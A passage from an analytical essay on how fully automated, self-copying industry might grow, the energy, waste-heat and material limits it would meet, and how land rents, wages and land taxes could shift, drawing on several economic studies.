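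Machinery and metal production could double within months, because they are small and the rest of the economy could divert a lot of resources to them. Electricity generation would grow much more slowly, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment for what they produce. According to Binder, it would double in about four years and double again in another two, while the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions. The first doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far below the eventual rate.

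This period could be unpleasant for anyone who isn't investing in robots. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. A company whose robots earn back their cost in six weeks can pay much more for cement than a family that wants a bigger kitchen. More people might even work in factories during the boom.

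So the no-harm reading of "unlimited" would fail during the years when output began to grow rapidly. AI systems working for different investors would compete hardest for transformers, machine tools and builders, because having more of these would let an investor produce more of everything later. People's wants would not run out soon either. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

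### Faster estimates

Binder has since asked how much faster the economy could grow if it stopped using production methods designed for human workers. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or personnel departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods might come back. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robot labour were almost free. Together these changes give a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Several of the adjustments are guesses, and Binder did not recalculate how fast the new methods would use up raw materials.

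Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. One of its two methods compares American manufacturers' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. Output is about half that value, so the factories would need about two years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI systems would manage the factories better.

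Their other method starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one to two years to account for the expense of building new robot factories in a hurry. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the comparison with factory capital, and both of their methods need large adjustments to arrive at a year.

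Forethought goes further than Binder in describing what happens next. As manufacturers gain experience, robots should become cheaper to make, and Forethought estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually the doubling time might fall to weeks or days. The note supports this with the example of fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. These animals show that small things with brains can multiply quickly, but a rat only has to make another rat, while the machines would have to make everything in a modern economy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast they could multiply.

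### The case for much slower growth

Most economists expect nothing like this. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They still expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively.

Moll and Imas ask readers to think about how much richer people will become rather than about growth rates. If growth averages 4.7% a year, people will be twice as rich in 15 years. If it averages 16.6%, they will be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on people who suggest a figure like 15% without considering what it implies. It does not show that such growth is impossible, and Moll and Imas say outright that standard growth theory allows it. A textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace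 workers.

They object that the explosion depends on several assumptions that all have to hold. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and firms have to find buyers and invest. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too many of the gains, and AI has to speed up research enormously.

In Binder's calculation, the economy grows by building more of the same machines, so it does not need faster research. The calculation also partly answers the worry about scarce physical inputs, which Moll and Imas include under spending. A shortage of metals would not stop the first few doublings, and electricity could replace oil, though growth would be slower.

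The dispute over automation is much harder to settle. Moll and Imas expect long delays before AI changes the whole economy. Binder replies that delays only postpone the explosion, and that a few tasks that machines can't do would not prevent it. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining task. If it were something like approving the safety of a reactor, most of the freed workers would not be much help.

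The economists Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". They measured how much automation had contributed to American growth over the past 70 years, then used the results to simulate what AI might do. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, reports that growth reaches only 13% by 2040 even in their fastest scenario, though the post's author expects at least 30% by then. Thirteen per cent would still be above the limit that Moll and Imas consider plausible. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, a result that surprised Epoch's researchers.

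Past growth supports the cautious side. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that 150 years of extraordinary inventions left American growth at about 2% a year, and that a vast fall in the cost of computing did not raise it. This record is strong evidence about partial automation, but it is weak evidence about full automation because none of those inventions allowed an economy to manufacture its own workforce.

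A fully automated economy might also lack buyers for what it produces. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. If machines take over the work, the workers lose their wages, and the owners can eat only so much themselves. Firms that expect weak sales may stop investing, and the economy could shrink even though it can produce more.

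The parable makes a convincing case that the owners' demand for fish is limited, but they could also want more machines, more land or a bigger army than their neighbours, and none of those wants has an obvious limit. Binder expects rivalry between countries and companies to keep investment high for this reason. An AI system with an insatiable goal would always want more, so there would be no limit on demand, the one thing that might hold back growth on Imas's island.

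### Physical output and GDP

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Moll and Imas predict GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because full automation would upend the prices needed for the conversion.

Real GDP and the output of machine-made goods can grow at very different rates. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth across all kinds of output, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose machine-made goods are so cheap that they make up only 5% of spending, and the other 95% goes to things people value because a human provides them. *What will be scarce?* predicts that the share spent on such things will grow. If machine-made output doubles in a year and human-provided output grows by 2%, real GDP grows by only about 7%.

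However, GDP includes investment. If robots and factories accounted for 60% of spending and production of them doubled, GDP would grow by more than 60%. A self-copying economy that reinvested most of its output would therefore show up in GDP statistics, at least until its machines became very cheap. Moll and Imas's argument requires investment to stay modest, while Binder's requires it to be enormous, so they disagree about how much owners would reinvest.

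They also have different time frames. Binder estimates what would follow full automation, which might arrive in 2030 or 2050, while Moll and Imas predict the next 10 to 15 years whether or not it arrives. If full automation comes in 2045, both views could be right.

Moll has bet on the slower forecast. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, at any time up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, so recovering from a recession doesn't count. The odds imply a 20% chance of this happening. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics later include them in the population.

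The bet is a fair test of what Moll and Imas predict, but a poor test of Binder's claim. If full automation arrived in 2032, machinery production could double within months, yet MacAskill's side could still lose the bet.

Physical output is a better guide than GDP for AI systems that compete over inputs. In the example where GDP grew by 7%, the factories doubled their output, so they would have needed about twice as much metal and electricity as the year before if their methods had not changed.

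## Energy on Earth: sunlight, land area and waste heat

When demand for energy compounds, it can reach even a limit thousands of times larger than present use surprisingly soon. People are more inclined to call energy unlimited than copper because the Sun delivers so much energy and the oceans hold an enormous stock of fuel for nuclear fusion.

The world uses energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts, which is roughly 2,200 watts per person. Some statistics give a total of 19 or 20 TW because they count certain sources differently, but the difference has little effect on what follows.

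Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6 petawatts (PW), or 6,000 TW. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and Binder's panels would deliver a fifth of that, or 40 watts. Over the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, that comes to about 6 PW. The estimate is generous because it assumes that all land, including places like Siberia, receives as much sunlight as a sunny site.

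According to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, an average of 340 watts of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere for each square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 173 PW in total. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 29% of it. The Earth absorbs the rest, about 240 watts per square metre or 122 PW.

### How quickly solar power could copy itself

The energy payback time of a power system is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it. This limits how fast the system can grow on its own energy, even if nothing else is scarce. If the payback time of solar panels is one year, a field of them needs a year to produce enough energy to build a second field of the same size. If new panels start work at once and also power construction, the shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about eight months in this example.

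With today's technology, electricity is the slowest part of a solar-powered economy to copy. Binder calculates that the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce the electricity for another power industry of the same size. Steelworks would need less than three weeks to make the steel for another set of steelworks.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how far engineers could shorten this. Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, so Binder applies the idea of short-lived machines to power and designs everything to last one year. The panel becomes a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would roll it out over the ground and staple it down, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over crops. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth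 of a millimetre thick. Batteries store power for the night by rusting iron and then turning the rust back into iron. They waste nearly half the energy they take in, but iron ore costs almost nothing.

Building a system that stores power and sends it 1,000 kilometres would take about 900,000 joules per watt of steady output. A watt supplies 86,400 joules a day, so the system would take 10.4 days to produce the energy used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and transmission lines. If the factories stood next to the panels, the time would fall to about four days.

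This leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels and cables. A factory in a slow-growing economy spreads that energy over decades of output, but in a very fast-growing one most factories are only a few weeks old and have produced little, so each panel accounts for a larger share. Binder finds that the full payback time in days is 10.4 plus 154 times the daily growth rate. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so it can reach at most about 5.4% a day. At that rate, the factories add about eight days, which makes the payback time nearly 19 days and the doubling time 13. Delays in processing materials and building plants raise the doubling time to 16 days. Doubling times for other versions of the design range from 9 to 23 days, and long waits between production steps could extend them to about a month.

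Several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody makes these perovskite panels at scale, and the battery's catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, work out how light each factory could be. But the result doesn't depend heavily on those guesses. Even with factories as heavy as today's, the system could double in about 32 days.

These figures apply only to power. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, which may be harder to speed up. Cheap power would remove one bottleneck, but others would limit growth at a rate not much higher. When Binder made energy free in a model of present-day production methods, the maximum growth rate of the whole economy rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

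Some elements would also run short. The table compares what the design needs with current reserves, in millions of tonnes.

| Element | For 100 TW | For 1 PW | For 6 PW | Current reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |

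Demand for caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, would already exceed reserves at 100 TW, which is only two or three doublings of present energy use. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a panel without caesium should be possible. At 1 PW, demand for tin and nickel would also exceed reserves, although known resources would cover the nickel.

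Binder expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of the land. That seems optimistic, since at 1 PW the power system alone would take 90% of today's copper reserves, not counting factory wiring. The table also counts each system only once, but everything wears out after a year, so the economy would have to recycle nearly all of this metal or mine it again every year.

### Why using energy warms the planet

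Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A data centre turns its electricity into warm air, and a car turns its fuel into warm brakes, tyres and exhaust. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate more.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much warmer. When the planet's temperature is steady, the energy coming in equals the energy going out:

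absorbed sunlight + waste heat = c × T⁴

T is the surface temperature in kelvin, which counts degrees Celsius from absolute zero, and c depends on the atmosphere. If waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight, or about 1.2 PW, the left side grows by 1%, so T must rise by a factor of 1.01^(1/4), or about 1.0025. The average surface temperature is about 288 K, so this 0.25% increase is a warming of about 0.7 °C.

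The actual warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds and ice change too. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues), a chapter of the UN climate panel's 2021 assessment, estimates that each extra 1.16 watts per square metre eventually warms the planet by 1 °C. Extra heat equal to one per cent of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would therefore cause about 2 °C of warming once the oceans had fully warmed. For comparison, the chapter puts the total heating effect of human activity from 1750 to 2019, mostly from greenhouse gases, at 2.72 watts per square metre. Waste heat now contributes only about 0.04 watts per square metre.

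Clean energy can still add waste heat to the planet. Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. A typical nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest on site. The electricity also becomes heat when people use it, so each watt of nuclear electricity adds about three watts of heat to the planet.

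Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, holds about 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. The supply of fusion energy is therefore close to unlimited, but using it would still harm others because each reactor's waste heat would warm the planet.

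Solar panels on the ground avoid most of this heating. Sunlight that hits bare ground mostly turns into heat. A panel converts some of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat later and perhaps somewhere else, but the total heat stays the same. The only new heat comes from light that the darker panel absorbs and the ground would have reflected into space.

How much heat a solar panel adds depends on how much sunlight the ground reflects. Suppose a site receives 200 watts per square metre, of which the ground would reflect 20% and the panel reflects 5%. The panel absorbs 30 watts more than the ground would and delivers 40 watts of electricity, whereas a nuclear station delivering 40 watts would add about 120 watts of heat. Over bright desert that reflects 35%, the panel would add 60 watts, more than the electricity it delivers. Over dark water it would add almost nothing. These figures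 slightly overestimate the heat added by panels, because air and clouds would have absorbed some of the reflected light.

With the middle figure, solar power would reach the 1% heat mark at about 1.6 PW of electricity and nuclear power at 0.4 PW. Electricity output could therefore double two more times with solar than with nuclear before reaching that mark. If panels covered all land, they would generate 6 PW of electricity, add about 4.5 PW of heat and warm the planet by 2.6 °C before feedbacks. Generating the same amount of electricity with nuclear power would warm it by about 10 °C.

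Solar power from space loses the heat advantage of ground-based solar because, as Balbi and Lingam note, mirrors or orbiting panels that send extra sunlight to Earth would add heat just as a reactor does.

### How many years of growth are left

The time it takes to reach a limit depends on its size and on the growth rate:

years = ln(limit ÷ 18 TW) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

The table applies this to four limits, assuming for the two heat limits that none of the energy comes from solar panels.

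| Limit | Power | 3% growth | 15% growth | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 PW | 143 years | 30 years | 6 years |
| Solar panels on all land | 6 PW | 197 years | 42 years | 8 years |
| Heat that causes 6 °C of warming before feedbacks | 10.5 PW | 215 years | 46 years | 9 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173 PW | 310 years | 66 years | 13 years |

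Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could collapse global biodiversity. At 3% growth, warming would reach that level 72 years after the 1% mark. If output doubled every year, as in the automated economy described earlier, it would take about three years. That would leave people very little time to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

Drexler's thousandfold increase in resources looks less plausible on these figures, at least on Earth. A thousand times today's energy use is 18 PW, three times what solar panels on all land could supply. Generating that much power from fusion would raise Earth's temperature by about 10 °C before feedbacks. Resources could grow faster than energy use, but producing a thousand times as much with 100 times the energy would require machines ten times as efficient.

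The growth rates in the table describe different things. Three per cent is roughly the growth rate of electricity generation, which rose 2.8% worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research group Ember reported in van der Leun's *World electricity supply and demand* (2026). Total energy use grew by only 1.7%, according to Energy Institute statistics in a Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Dünyada temiz kaynaklardan enerji tedarikinde yeni bir dönüm noktasına ulaşıldı*. At 1.7% a year, heat would reach the 1% mark in about 250 years.

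The 15% figure comes from Nachtrieb and Smith, who found that AI's electricity use had grown at about that rate over five years. They give each limit a fixed number, k, and divide it by the growth rate to get the years remaining. For the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C, k is about 10. That gives 333 years at 3% growth and 67 years at 15%. (Their calculation starts from about −18 °C, the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual average of 15 °C gives a k of 9.3 and brings the second date forward to 62 years.)

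Boiling is a strange limit to use, because the planet would become unlivable long before then. At 15% growth, the 1% mark comes 37 years before Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling point, so in that respect their headline figure makes the problem look more distant than it is.

It exaggerates in another respect, because the 67-year figure applies AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.05 TW. If AI's electricity use alone grew at 15% a year from that level, it would reach the 1% mark in about 72 years instead of 30. Nachtrieb and Smith do separate the two in a simulation, with 15% annual growth for AI and 2% for everything else. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation leaves out climate change, so its fusion reactors keep running after their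 heat would have made the planet uninhabitable.

### What could change the answer

The most hopeful possibility is that energy demand levels off. Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, note that the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner projected 7% yearly growth in energy use, which matched the data in the 1970s. At that rate, energy use would have grown 29-fold in fifty years. Growth has since slowed to around 2% a year, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues think it could reach zero.

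They also compare ten scenarios for the Earth's technology a thousand years from now. In nine of them, energy use stays below about 0.6 PW, half the 1% heat mark. The scenarios show that a technological civilisation could plausibly stay within the limit, but they are imagined, self-consistent futures and provide little evidence of which is likely.

If growth stopped early enough, energy use would never reach the heat limit. But the past slowdown happened in an economy that served human wants and depended on human workers. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's energy use, including high electricity prices and a shortage of text to train on. These are good reasons to doubt that today's data centre boom will last for decades, but they apply less to an economy of self-copying factories driven by rivalry or insatiable goals.

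Greater efficiency would delay the limit, but not for long if growth is fast. If machines did the same work with a tenth of the energy, the economy could grow ten times as large before reaching the same limit. That would delay it by 78 years at 3% annual growth, 16 years at 15%, and a little over three years if the economy doubled every year. Balbi and Lingam likewise find that cutting waste heat tenfold makes only a modest difference to their timescales.

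Even that assumes nobody responds to cheaper energy services by using more of them. In 2025, efficiency improved by 2% but total energy use rose by 1.7%, according to the Energy Institute. Efficiency gains also have physical limits. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy.

People could also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight with particles in the air or shades in space. Blocking about 1% of sunlight would cancel the warming from the first 1.2 PW of waste heat. But if waste heat doubled every year, the amount of sunlight blocked would have to double too, leaving less for crops and solar panels. Everyone would also depend on whoever controlled the system.

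Moving industry off Earth would raise the limit much further, up to the energy that collectors around the Sun could capture. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) warns that space is a poorer heat sink than it seems. With no air or water to carry heat away, a data centre in orbit has to radiate all of it. At room temperature, each side of a radiator gives off about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need over a square kilometre of two-sided panel, without allowing for heat from the Sun.

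Rocket launches also heat the Earth. Suppose that putting a kilogram into orbit takes 500 million joules of fuel, and each kilogram then runs 100 watts of computing. The satellite would have to operate for about two months to keep as much heat off the Earth as its launch produced. That is a manageable cost if the satellite lasts for years, though a bigger one for equipment designed to wear out quickly. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved to space.)

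Computing is well suited to moving off Earth because its results can return by radio, which adds almost no heat. Work that has to happen on the ground is harder to move. For example, an AI system building homes for people in Lagos needs power in Lagos, and the heat from that power counts against the same planetary limit as everyone else's. If AI systems with different principals all kept their heaviest industry on Earth, each would get the full benefit of its own reactors but bear only a small part of the warming those reactors caused.

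## Land when manufactured goods become cheap

A fully automated economy could build more factories, mines and power stations, but it could add very little to the Earth's land area. Machines can make up for some of the shortage, for instance by building homes in towers or growing food indoors. How much a fixed supply of land slows growth depends on how far machines can substitute for land.

### Growth with a fixed amount of land

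Trammell and Korinek start from a standard formula for an economy's output. Once machines can do all the work, labour hardly matters and the formula becomes:

output = A × capital^(1 − s) × land^s

A measures technology, and s is landowners' share of income. Trammell and Korinek use "land" to mean natural resources in general, whose owners receive less than 5% of income today.

Suppose owners reinvest a constant fraction of output. In the long run, capital then grows at the same rate as output, while land doesn't grow at all. Output growth therefore equals the growth of A plus (1 − s) times output growth, which simplifies to:

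long-run growth = growth of A ÷ s

If technology improves by 2% a year and s is 0.05, the economy grows by 40% a year. The 2% improvement raises output by 2%, which pays for 2% more machines. Those machines raise output by another 1.9%, which pays for still more machines, and the rounds add up to 40%. Today the same improvement produces only about 3% growth, because capital earns about a third of income and workers can't be manufactured.

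If technology stood still, growth would eventually stop, but in this formula land slows it very little. Ten times as many machines would still produce 8.9 times as much. If machines could at first build half their own number each year while a tenth of them wore out, growth would continue until there were 95 trillion times as many machines. The formula is unreliable at that scale, since waste heat could warm the planet noticeably at about 67 times today's energy use.

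The formula assumes that machines can always replace a bit more land, however little land each of them has left. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can take the place of another. It equals 1 in the formula above. If it were 0.5, the formula would become:

output = 1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ capital + 0.05 ÷ land)

Here output, capital and land all start at 1. As capital grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at 0.05. Without better technology, output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

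| Capital | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Landowners' share of income if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 708 | 19.6 | 98% |

Engineers could raise the ceiling by finding ways to get more out of each hectare, but in the long run the economy would grow only as fast as this land-saving technology improved. If it improved by 2% a year, growth would settle at 2% instead of 40%.

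Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a ceiling will matter in the foreseeable future. The share of income going to natural resources is small and not noticeably rising, and people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew by 40% a year along with output, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 25 years.

Fast growth may also lower the elasticity. Trammell and Korinek cite studies of energy that often find an elasticity well below 1 over short periods and a much higher one over long periods, because businesses need time to change their methods. They would have little time to do so in an economy that doubled every two years, so the ceiling could start to matter sooner than today's small resource share suggests.

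### Why cheap goods don't always make land dearer

With an elasticity of 1, landowners collect 5% of output forever, so their rents grow as fast as the economy. Song shows that whether automation enriches landowners depends on how many more goods people buy as goods get cheaper. If people spend less on goods in total, they have more left to bid for land.

Song's model economy has machine-made goods, a fixed amount of land, and a basic resource that people can either use directly or supply to factories. The resource could be electricity, which homes and factories share. Its total quantity, M, is fixed, and all prices are measured in units of it. The model then gives an exact rule:

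total land rent = (β ÷ γ) × (M − total spending on machine-made goods)

β and γ measure how strongly people want land and household electricity. The rule is easy to derive. After buying goods, everyone divides the rest of their money between land and household electricity in the ratio β to γ, so total rent is β ÷ γ times household electricity use. Households use whatever electricity the factories don't. Factories make no profit in this model, so the electricity they use is worth exactly what people spend on goods.

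Suppose M is 100 and people want land and household electricity equally, so β ÷ γ is 1. Machines then become ten times as productive, and the price of goods falls by 90%.

| | Goods bought | Price | Spending on goods | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | 40 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| People buy 5 times as much | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 80 |
| People buy 10 times as much | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 60 |
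| People buy 15 times as much | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 40 |

In the last row, people want so many more goods that the factories use more electricity than before. Households have less left over, so they bid less for land. Even if spending on goods fell to zero, rent in this example could rise only to 100.

When everyone in the model is identical, automation's effect on rents depends on how quickly extra goods become less valuable to people as they get more of them. Rents rise if each doubling of their goods is worth less to them than the last, stay the same if each doubling is worth the same, as in Drexler's logarithmic example, and fall if each doubling is worth more.

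Taken literally, this means that an AI system with an insatiable goal that required machine-made goods would make land cheaper. That conclusion relies on two simplifications in Song's model. The first is that factories occupy no land, whereas real factories and the solar panels that power them do. The second is that the total amount of the basic resource never grows. In a self-copying economy it could double along with everything else, and if spending on goods doubled too, rents would double under the rule. Song's result is best read as a correction to the claim that cheap goods are enough to raise rents, and it gives little reason to expect cheap land in a fast-growing economy.

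Song acknowledges other limits. A monopoly could keep prices high even if goods cost almost nothing to make. Higher rents could lead builders to add floors, which the model rules out, and people may compete for a good address just to outdo their neighbours. AI tools helped with the algebra, and the paper states that its human authors had to check every proof by hand. Readers can verify the simple rent rule themselves, but the longer results deserve more caution.

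### Who gets to use the land

In the earlier example from Song's model, each person's share of land use was the average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. Owning land therefore helps protect people from being outbid. Someone who owns 2% of all land and almost nothing else can keep using 1% of all land however rich everyone else becomes, because richer bidders also raise the value of the land that person owns.

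People without land have no such protection. If a tenant's share of purchasing power fell from 2% to 0.02%, the tenant's share of land use would fall from 1% to 0.01%, even if the tenant had as much money as before. Likewise, an AI agent whose principal owned no land could keep its share of land use only if the principal's purchasing power kept up with that of other principals.

Dividing land equally does not always make access more equal, though. Suppose Ana has 80% of the purchasing power and 20% of the land, while Ben has 20% and 80%. Each uses half the land. If a reform then splits ownership equally, Ana's share of land use rises to 65%. In Song's simulation of 200 people, equalising land ownership halves inequality of access when the same people hold most of the land and purchasing power, but creates inequality when the two had exactly offset each other.

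Redistributing money from rich people to poor people raises the price of land if the poor would spend more of each extra dollar on land than the rich would.

Computing power, like land, is fixed in quantity in the short run, but in Song's simulations, described earlier, its rent lasts only while people want more than it can provide. The rent vanishes where people want a fixed amount of output and better technology lets the same chips produce it with less and less of every other input. Chips earn a fixed 35% of the cost of production, so their income disappears along with that cost. In the simulation where capacity stays too small, owning an extra percentage point of the chips adds about 0.3 points to a person's share of land use, compared with almost nothing where the rent vanishes.

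### People who own only their labour

Most people's main asset is their ability to work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens to wages once computers can do every kind of work at some cost. An employer will not pay a bookkeeper $30 an hour if computing power that costs $4 an hour can do the same job. Restrepo shows that wages eventually settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. They stay above zero because a person who does the job frees that computing power for something else.

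Total wages then stop growing while output keeps rising, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. In the model, labour's share would fall below 1% once computers had about 100 times the capacity of all human brains combined. Reaching that point would require roughly a million to a billion times the estimated computing power. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the increase would take about 16 to 25 years.

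Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. Restrepo imagines a few workers setting up a zone without AI and producing things exactly as people used to. They could earn at least their old wages there, so if the market uses workers efficiently, they must earn at least as much outside the zone.

But the workers in this zone would have to bid against the automated economy for somewhere to live and work. Restrepo accepts that the argument breaks down if land or another resource is scarce, but replies in a footnote that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour. That is true on average, but it doesn't help someone who rents.

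Suppose a worker earns 100, spends 70 on goods and pays 30 in rent. If goods become 90% cheaper, they cost 7, and the worker is better off as long as the rent stays below 93. If the rent rises above that, the worker is worse off. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a page from a group that favours taxing land, quotes a 2019 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that describes this outcome. When land becomes the main constraint, real wages fall, and workers move to cheaper housing at the edge of the city and spend longer commuting.

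How far wages would fall depends on how well machines can substitute for workers. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, wages fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology keeps making the machines more productive. Wages can rise if the substitution is imperfect. When landowners earn 5% of income, this requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers below 20. Because that threshold is high, even a modest lasting difference between what people and machines can do would support wages. However, full automation in the strict sense might remove that difference.

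Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that physical work may be much harder to automate than office work. If some essential physical job could never be automated, workers would keep a constant share of income. In Bara's numerical example, however, physical work does become automatable after about 92 years, compared with about 12 for office work, and workers receive half of all income in between. The example assumes that computing power grows by only 22% a year. If it doubled every ten months, physical work would become automatable after about 22 years.

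### Taxing and sharing land rent

If landowners gain while wages stagnate, governments could tax land rent and share out the revenue. The American writer Henry George popularized this idea in 1879. Suppose a plot earns $10,000 a year and the government takes $8,000 of it. The owner can't charge tenants more, because the tax hasn't changed how many plots there are or how much tenants will pay for them. A heavy tax on robots, by contrast, would lead people to build fewer of them.

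Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, conclude that taxes on fixed factors such as land will become more valuable as AI reduces the wages that governments now tax. They extend the idea to radio frequencies, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can reproduce. In their model, a government that can't raise enough from consumption taxes should tax land income until people who own more land are no longer better off than others.

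A land tax could also collect money from AI systems that never buy consumer goods. Korinek and Lockwood worry about a future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn, so they would avoid sales taxes. They suggest taxing this capital annually, at about 4% in their simplest model. But that would slow its growth, whereas a tax on land rent wouldn't discourage anyone from building machines. An AI system with an insatiable goal would still owe tax on the land its factories occupied.

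The tax works this well only if officials can tell rent from the reward for effort. Part of a site's value may come from drainage or roads that the owner paid for. Korinek and Lockwood point out that mineral deposits look fixed but companies can discover more of them, so a heavy tax could leave useful deposits undiscovered. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns widely. But companies have to build the chips, and they would build fewer if they expected the state to take most of the returns.

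Most of the income available to tax may also come from sources other than land. If land earns 5% of all income, a 100% tax on those earnings would raise only that 5%, although in an economy ten times as large, it would equal half of today's output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which focuses on Britain, finds that the lasting profits go to the owners of AI software. Firms pay these owners licence fees and deduct the fees from their own taxable profits, so an ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing. The paper recommends a levy on AI revenue instead. Its finding about profits depends on AI companies remaining powerful enough to charge high fees. If competition lowered the fees, more of the gains could go to landowners.

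Existing owners could object that the tax is unfair. If investors expect a 5% return, a plot that earns $10,000 a year in rent sells for about $200,000. An 80% tax on that rent would reduce the plot's value to only $40,000. Someone who bought it the year before would lose $160,000, while the next buyer would lose nothing. Phasing in the tax would reduce the loss, but owners would still have good reason to oppose it.

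New Zealand may soon test how strong that opposition is. The Opportunity Party's *Tax Reset* proposes an annual tax of 1.75% on the value of land to fund a Citizen's Income of up to NZ$370 a week for almost every adult. Retirees could defer the tax until they or their heirs sold the property. Leaving aside changes to other taxes and benefits, an adult who received the full NZ$19,400 a year would pay more in land tax than they received only if their land were worth more than about NZ$1.1 million. The tax is much milder than George's and would take about a quarter of the land's rent if investors wanted a 5% return.

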